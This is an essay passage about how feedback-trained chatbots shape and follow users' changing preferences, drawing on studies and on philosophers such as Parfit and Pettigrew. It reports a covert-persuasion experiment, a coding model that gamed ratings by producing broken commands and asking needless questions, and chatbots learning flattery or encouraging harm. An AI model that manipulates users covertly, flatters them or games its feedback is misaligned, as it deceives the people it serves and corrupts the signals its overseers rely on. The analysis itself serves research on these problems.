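In all these experiments, people agreed to talk about a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

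Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on basic income, the hidden campaign would have moved 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

In the hidden campaign, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people it was supposed to persuade, 40% never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Among people the arguments reached, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that praised it. The effect was 0.168, and 60% of it remained three weeks later, so the assistant could persuade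 people once they were discussing the subject.

Users in the hidden campaign were also somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. This affects the feedback loop because training on approval discourages argument and encourages flattery. When Velez and colleagues had the assistant answer the same messages with openly persuasive instructions, a reward model that stood in for users' preferences scored those answers 0.41 standard deviations lower than the hidden campaign's. A chatbot trained on approval is therefore more likely to strengthen opinions its users already hold than to change them. This is consistent with the simulated political conversations, in which the model learned to agree with everyone.

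Velez and colleagues tested a restrained instruction on one fairly obscure issue, so a determined company might have a larger effect. They suggest that outside auditors could catch such a campaign by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time. That should work for an instruction applied to all users, but it could easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of them.

Developers who measure influence only with opinion surveys could also miss changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The versions that changed attitudes most differed from those that changed behaviour most.

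### Why frequent updates tighten the loop

Some companies already update models several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, retrains its Composer model on users' interactions and produces a new version every five hours. For a model that suggests code as people type, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept slightly more of Composer's edits as a result, and dissatisfied replies fell by about 3%. But the model also learned to avoid bad ratings by producing broken commands and to postpone edits by asking needless questions. These tricks were fairly easy to discover because programmers can check whether code works, whereas a user who receives comforting but one-sided advice has no such check.

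More frequent updates can speed up the loop, but they don't change where it ends. In the earlier example, the chatbot drifts towards 10 points, and about ten updates take it 90% of the way. That would take ten years with yearly updates, which gives people plenty of time to notice. It could take about two days with an update every five hours, although users' opinions would rarely change that fast.

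A system that updates within hours has to learn from reactions measured within hours of a conversation, when the conversation's influence is strongest. Updating this quickly also leaves little time for human review. OpenAI took about two days to conclude that its April update had gone wrong. In that time, a company that released a version every five hours would have released nine more.

### Waiting before asking

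Delayed evaluation means asking people what they think of an answer days or weeks after they received it. By then, someone whose flight was never booked has found out, and someone who followed bad advice may regret it. The answer's persuasive effect has also partly worn off. If 40% of the influence in the earlier example remains after a month, its strength falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and the 2-point bias grows to 2.9 points instead of 10.

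The system learns slowly, so it might reassure depositors for a month after a bank had failed. Many people won't reply or will have forgotten the system's answer, and those who do reply may differ from the rest. Other events will also have affected them. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, are much harder to predict from individual answers than heart reactions are.

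Delayed feedback can also favour the wrong kind of influence, because a model that learned from opinions collected a month later would still be rewarded for persuasion that lasts, though not for persuasion that wears off in a week. Developers could reduce this risk by using quick feedback for matters users can check, such as whether an answer was clear, and delayed feedback for advice and opinions.

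### Keeping some people unexposed

A developer can measure a system's influence by comparing its users with similar people who don't use it. The simplest way is to keep a random group, say one user in 20, on an older version that doesn't learn from feedback. If 70% of ordinary users prefer the reassuring answer but only 60% of the random group do, the updates probably caused the 10-point gap, because news would have affected both groups. Velez and colleagues could detect the small effect they found only because they had such a comparison group.

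Detecting a small effect requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference on an evenly divided question, a developer would need about 39,000 people in each group. The developer of a major chatbot can easily reach that number, but a project with 40 contractors cannot. People in the unexposed group also talk to ordinary users and read text that chatbots helped write, so the difference between the groups looks smaller than the system's real effect. If the comparison group still uses an older version, the developer can measure the effect of the updates but not the effect of chatbots in general.

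The comparison doesn't show whether an influence is good. The chatbot could have caused the 10-point gap by making people careless or by teaching them how deposit insurance works. A developer who learned only from the unexposed group would exclude both kinds of influence, much as the natural shifts notion does, and would lose the benefit of anything the chatbot had taught. People in that group would also miss real improvements. After a bank failure, the developer would have to choose between giving them outdated advice and ending the experiment.

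### Limiting how far ahead a system optimises

A system that looks only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, since the first step loses 100 and there isn't enough time to make up the loss. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes many steps to achieve.

But a short horizon makes other kinds of influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues use the example of a site that can recommend either solid news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes readers trust the site less later. Only a system with a longer horizon accounts for that loss of trust, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The simulated therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour from conversations of a single exchange. A short horizon also makes a system worse at tasks such as teaching, where a hard exercise today may only help the student next month.

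Repeated updates can also undo the effect of limiting a system to a short horizon. If one version makes some users easier to please, those users will rate its answers higher, and the next update will reinforce the behavior that changed them. Training then rewards long-term influence even though each update optimizes only for the next answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. A developer who relies on a short horizon would therefore still need an unexposed group to find out whether users were changing from one update to the next.

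## Which moment's preferences should count

A developer who knows how opinion on a question has changed, why it changed, and how much of the change their own chatbot caused must still decide whether to serve what people want now, what they wanted last month, or some combination. The main candidates are the latest preference, an average over time, the preference people would have if they were informed and calm, and their preference about how their preferences should change. Each gives poor results in some ordinary cases, and the reason a preference changed is usually more useful than the date in deciding which to serve.

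### The latest preference

The case for following the latest preference is simple:

1. A system should serve people as they are now.
2. People's latest answers show what they want now.
3. Therefore, the system should follow their latest answers.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives a strong defence of something like the first premise. He discusses a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the young man to give both sets of values equal weight, because the young man believes that one set is justified and the other worthless. If the young man expected to grow wiser, and so thought his later values would be better justified, he would in effect hold them already.

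But this argument is about someone deciding for himself. A developer sees only that a user said one thing in March and another in June, and needs a different reason to prefer the June answer. One reason is that the user will live with the results in June, but that supports the latest preference only when the results arrive immediately. Advice about a pension, for example, should also consider what the user will want in retirement.

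The second premise is even weaker. On the hardest kidney decisions, people gave a different answer from their usual one about a fifth of the time, so one recent answer can be a poor guide even to what someone wants today.

### The average over time

Averaging treats a life as a series of selves:

1. A person's selves at different times are like the members of a group.
2. A fair decision for a group takes every member's preferences into account.
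3. Therefore, a fair decision takes account of what the person prefers at every time.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a version of this view. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In his theory, each past, present and future self has a utility for every outcome, which is a number for how much that self values it. Each self also has a weight, and the weights add up to one:

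value of an outcome = sum of (each self's weight × that self's utility)

If the outcome is uncertain, the person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability they now assign to it. Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs, because sensible present beliefs already take past evidence into account. This suggests that a system should use the latest opinion when news has changed what people believe, and consider averaging when their values have changed. Ratings of chatbot answers don't distinguish between these two kinds of change. A depositor who switches to the cautious answer may have learned about a bank failure or become more averse to risk.

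Pettigrew illustrates the weights with Aneri, who can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or a police officer, which she expects would lead her to adopt values that suit police work. Her past, present and future selves all rate conservation work at 6. Her past and present selves rate police work at 2, but her future self would rate it at 18. With equal weights, police work scores higher, at 7.3 to 6. It scores higher whenever her future self has more than a quarter of the weight.

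Pettigrew finds almost no rule of rationality that fixes how much weight people should give their past, present and future selves. He argues that they don't have to weight these selves equally, because that would require them to act on values they hardly recognise as their own. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one through shared memories, similar values or past sacrifices. For example, if someone abandons music for physics, the years she spent studying music may be a reason to give her musical self's values some weight.

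Giving more weight to selves with similar values can justify questionable commitments as well as charitable ones. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, knowing that he will later want to leave the money to his children. His retired self gets less weight because its values differ from his current ones, so the theory favours the commitment. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) reverses the case. Fernanda now wants to spend the 10% on quirky portraits but will later want to give it to charity, and the same reasoning tells her to commit to the portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda's later values may deserve more weight because they are morally better, and that the theory offers limited practical guidance. A developer who could choose almost any weights could justify almost any decision.

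The comparison with a group also fails because a group usually has its members before it decides, while Aneri's police self will exist only if she takes the job. A system that averages over selves can therefore raise the average by creating selves who are easy to please, as Bob's system did when it made him a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew recognises this danger. With equal weights, his formula can imply that an activist should make peace with an oppressive society instead of trying to change it. He calls that conclusion monstrous in some cases, and it is one reason he favours selves whose values are close to the present ones.

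An outvoted member of a group also still holds the losing opinion, but once a person abandons an opinion, there may be no one left who holds it. Parfit argues that people can usually ignore a desire they lost by changing their mind. Even a desire that simply faded seems to no longer give them a strong reason to act. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He never decided that poetry was less worthwhile, but he finds it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems.

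Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that averaging over moments ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person. This unity affects who has the authority to change an instruction. Most people would accept that Alice can cancel her own instruction to refuse her fast food, but they wouldn't let a stranger cancel it.

Weights that favour the present self also change as time passes, which can lose a person money. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone pays for *Hamilton* tickets in the morning, then pays again in the afternoon to swap them for tickets to a show that was free all along. Pettigrew replies that a tendency to do this isn't irrational, since the person may never be offered both trades. That reply is less convincing for a platform that makes a decision every hour, especially if organised groups can influence which choices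 it faces.

### What people would want if informed and calm

This candidate replaces people's actual answers with better ones:

1. What people want depends partly on their beliefs and on the state they are in.
2. Correcting false beliefs and removing panic gets rid of mistakes but leaves people's values alone.
3. Therefore, a system should serve what people would want if they were informed and calm.

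The second premise works well for depositors who don't know that their bank has failed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but point out that some changes in preference don't correct a mistake. People may practise an art in order to appreciate it, or drift into a new way of life, and neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. People can also adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

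The preferences people have when calm aren't always better than the ones they have when afraid, because fear can be reasonable, as when a bank is failing. Pettigrew compares two atheists who ask for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill asks out of terror. Brenda asks because she converted a few days earlier, after returning repeatedly to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she thought she had many years to live. Pettigrew argues that Brenda's values have changed, while fear is stopping Bill from acting on his. A system that recorded only the requests couldn't distinguish the two cases. Even if Pettigrew is right about Bill, few people would want a nurse to refuse his request.

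Someone also has to work out what people would want under conditions they aren't in. Deliberative polls come close to measuring this, although people often return to their earlier views afterward. Without such a measurement, developers can easily mistake their own opinions for what an informed public would think.

### Preferences about preferences

People can also have a say in how they change:

1. People have preferences about which of their preferences should guide them.
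2. These higher-order preferences show which changes they accept as their own.
3. Therefore, a system should follow the changes people endorse and resist those they reject.

Giang, an example from Pettigrew, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. An assistant that encouraged him to see a more light-hearted friend would be changing his preferences in a way he wants. But many people have never thought about how a chatbot should change their preferences, and would probably make up an answer if asked.

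Higher-order preferences also change. Alice may come to think she was wrong to restrict herself, and Bob approves of his conversion once it has happened. The developer then has to decide which moment's higher-order preferences to follow. In a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that higher-order preferences deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives to rejecting a solution based on them.

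Higher-order preferences are most useful when people foresee a particular change and give instructions in advance. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew knew which Ulysses to trust. They had good reason to trust the earlier one, because he had not yet heard the song, he predicted exactly how it would affect him, and his order expired once the ship had passed.

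Pettigrew retells a harder case from Parfit. A young Russian socialist signs a document that will give his future inheritance to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, as though his younger self were someone else and he couldn't release her from a promise she made to the young man. But the young man's instruction never expires, and if young people could bind their older selves for life, nobody could correct a youthful mistake. With Alice, an assistant could compromise by delaying her cancellation for a day.

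Binding a public is harder. Many writers have described constitutions as a way for a people to protect itself against its own predictable bad decisions. The political theorist Jon Elster once took a similar view, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) he came to see more truth in a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands. Elster considers this too stark, but notes that even Ulysses constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. If 60% of users vote for a rule that delays future decisions, the rule also binds the other 40% and everyone who joins later, so those people need some way to repeal it.

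### Agreed norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. On this view, annotators' choices are evidence about the standard the AI should follow.

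This helps with changes over time because a standard can stay the same while the right answer changes. For example, if people have already voted on a rule for what to tell depositors when a bank fails, they don't need to vote again when one fails.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a good assistant should admit when a choice has no clearly best option and let people's values grow without manipulating them, though they don't fully define manipulation. Norms also come from what people agreed at a particular time, so the question of which moment's preferences should count comes up again whenever somebody wants to revise one. But this happens less often than preferences change, and people can prepare properly for a revision.

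Negotiating every decision would take too long. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that systems approximate the agreement people would reach, using methods that fit the time and resources available. For example, a chatbot could apply a simple rule within the hour, while a slower consultation decides what that rule should be.

### Three cases

A change of preference, even a temporary one, has a good claim to be legitimate if it came from new and accurate information, reflection, or an influence that the person knowingly agreed to. These criteria and the four candidates give different results in the following cases.

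A community shares a chatbot. For a month, 40% of members have wanted to stop it from explaining how locks work. The day after a violent burglary, 70% vote to ban such explanations.

**A minority that learns of a harm.** A tenth of a chatbot's users take a certain medicine. They learn that a sleep remedy the chatbot recommends is dangerous for them, and their support for the recommendation falls permanently from 80% to 10%. Everyone else's support stays at 80%.

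**A tired rater.** An annotator begins a long session by weighing eight criteria and ends it by looking at one.

| Whose preferences count | Lock ban | Sleep remedy | Tired rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | Ban at once | Keep recommending it, since 73% still approve | Use the single criterion |
| Average over time | No ban, since the 31-day average is 41% | Keep recommending it | Mix the early and late criteria |
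| Informed and calm | Depends on whether the chatbot helped the burglar | Warn people who take the medicine | Ask again after a rest |
| Higher-order | Depends on what members want to happen after a shock | Warn them, if users want advice to follow the evidence | Use the criteria the rater wants to use |

The burglary is relevant new information if the burglar learned from the chatbot, and an independent investigator could check this. If he didn't, the crime has mostly made members think about a risk they already knew of. They have had little time to reflect, and they didn't agree to be influenced by alarming news coverage. After reflecting, they may still decide that they had been too relaxed about locks. Only the members can judge that, so the platform could impose a temporary ban and ask them again once they know the facts.

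Waiting would be a mistake in the medical case, because the change is based on information that pharmacists can confirm and that majority voting hides, however recent the votes are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to people directly affected by a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. In some disputes they would even let the person with the strongest objection decide. The chatbot doesn't need to do that here, since it can warn the people who take the medicine and keep recommending the remedy to others.

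The rater has learned nothing new about the answers, so the change is legitimate only if it came from reflection. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell reflection from fatigue from choices alone, so the rater is the best judge of the cause. On another day, the platform could show the rater some early and late choices in random order and ask which they stand by and why. For people who keep weighing many factors, Keswani and colleagues suggest following their current preferences while pointing out where they have contradicted themselves.

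### The charge of paternalism

The most serious objection is that anyone who can call a reaction temporary can overrule the public. Lasting and temporary changes look the same at first, so the label depends on a prediction, and the designers who make it may have their own interests. A company that would lose users under the lock ban has a reason to call the vote a temporary reaction. Waiting can also make the prediction look correct. People often stop worrying because they forget about a risk, and a designer who delays long enough can count their forgetting as agreement.

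Pettigrew explains why designers would prove little by replying that people will be glad of the delay later. In his example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child and be glad that she didn't, but this is a poor reason to conceive now. In a paper on nudges (small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards one option), Pettigrew discusses a related worry from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. If a nudge changes someone's values, that person may approve of it afterwards only because it worked.

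A better reply is to limit the designers' discretion. They can publish the rule beforehand, so that nobody decides after a vote whether it was hasty. This prevents favouritism in individual cases, but designers can still choose a rule whose effects they foresee. If shocks mostly lead people to demand restrictions, a rule that delays every sudden change will mostly delay restrictions. The public should therefore approve the rule too, ideally when no dispute is under way.

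The designers should also apply the rule whichever way opinion moves. If the lock ban needs a second vote after a week, a sudden demand to lift it should need one too, even if lifting it would please the company. A public log would let outsiders check whether the rule is applied evenly. If a platform had delayed 18 of 20 proposed restrictions but only 2 of 20 proposals to relax one, it would have to show that the proposed restrictions followed sudden jumps in opinion far more often than the proposals to relax them did.

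Finally, people need a way to contest a delay. A panel of randomly chosen members could hear the evidence within a day and put the vote into effect if the platform couldn't justify waiting. The default also determines who benefits when members forget to revisit the vote. The designers benefit if it lapses unless members confirm it, while the voters benefit if it takes effect after a week unless members reverse it.

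Even with these protections, the public may have to wait a few days for something it wants, and people who opposed the rule have to wait too. The delay is easier to defend when the public made the rule and can repeal it than when designers imposed it for the public's own good.

### Matching speed to reversibility

Another proposal is to set the speed of response by how costly and how reversible a mistake would be. Suppose that waiting a few days would settle whether a change is one the system should follow. Acting at once risks a mistaken change, while waiting does harm if the change was right. Acting at once has the lower expected harm if:

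chance that the change is right > harm of a mistaken change / (harm of a mistaken change + harm of waiting)

The harms below are invented, and the first column of numbers includes the difficulty of undoing the decision:

| Decision | Harm of a mistaken change | Harm of waiting | Act at once if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn depositors about a bank | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Ban lock questions for a week | 2 | 3 | 40% |
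| Ban lock questions permanently | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| Make the chatbot more cheerful | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

High stakes don't always call for caution, because waiting may do more harm than acting. The chatbot should warn depositors even if the alarm is probably false. A trivial matter such as its tone doesn't call for haste, even though a mistake there would do little damage. The platform can often lower the threshold for acting by making a decision easier to reverse, for example by banning lock questions for a week instead of permanently.

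Reversible decisions also make it less urgent to settle whose preferences count. If the community might change its mind next month, a ban that expires leaves next month's members free to decide, and nobody has to work out in advance how much weight to give their preferences. But keeping every option open can become an excuse for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues found this fault in the strictest of their eight notions of alignment.

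Developers can easily overestimate how reversible a decision is. OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day, but that couldn't undo what users had done on the flattering model's advice. If a chatbot has also influenced its users' opinions, some of that influence will still affect the next round of feedback after the developer withdraws the model.

The designers could also reintroduce their own preferences through the estimates of harm. If they scored the harm of a mistaken week-long ban at 12 instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 40% to 80%. The people affected should therefore help set the scores before a dispute begins, though locksmiths and burglary victims will probably disagree about them.
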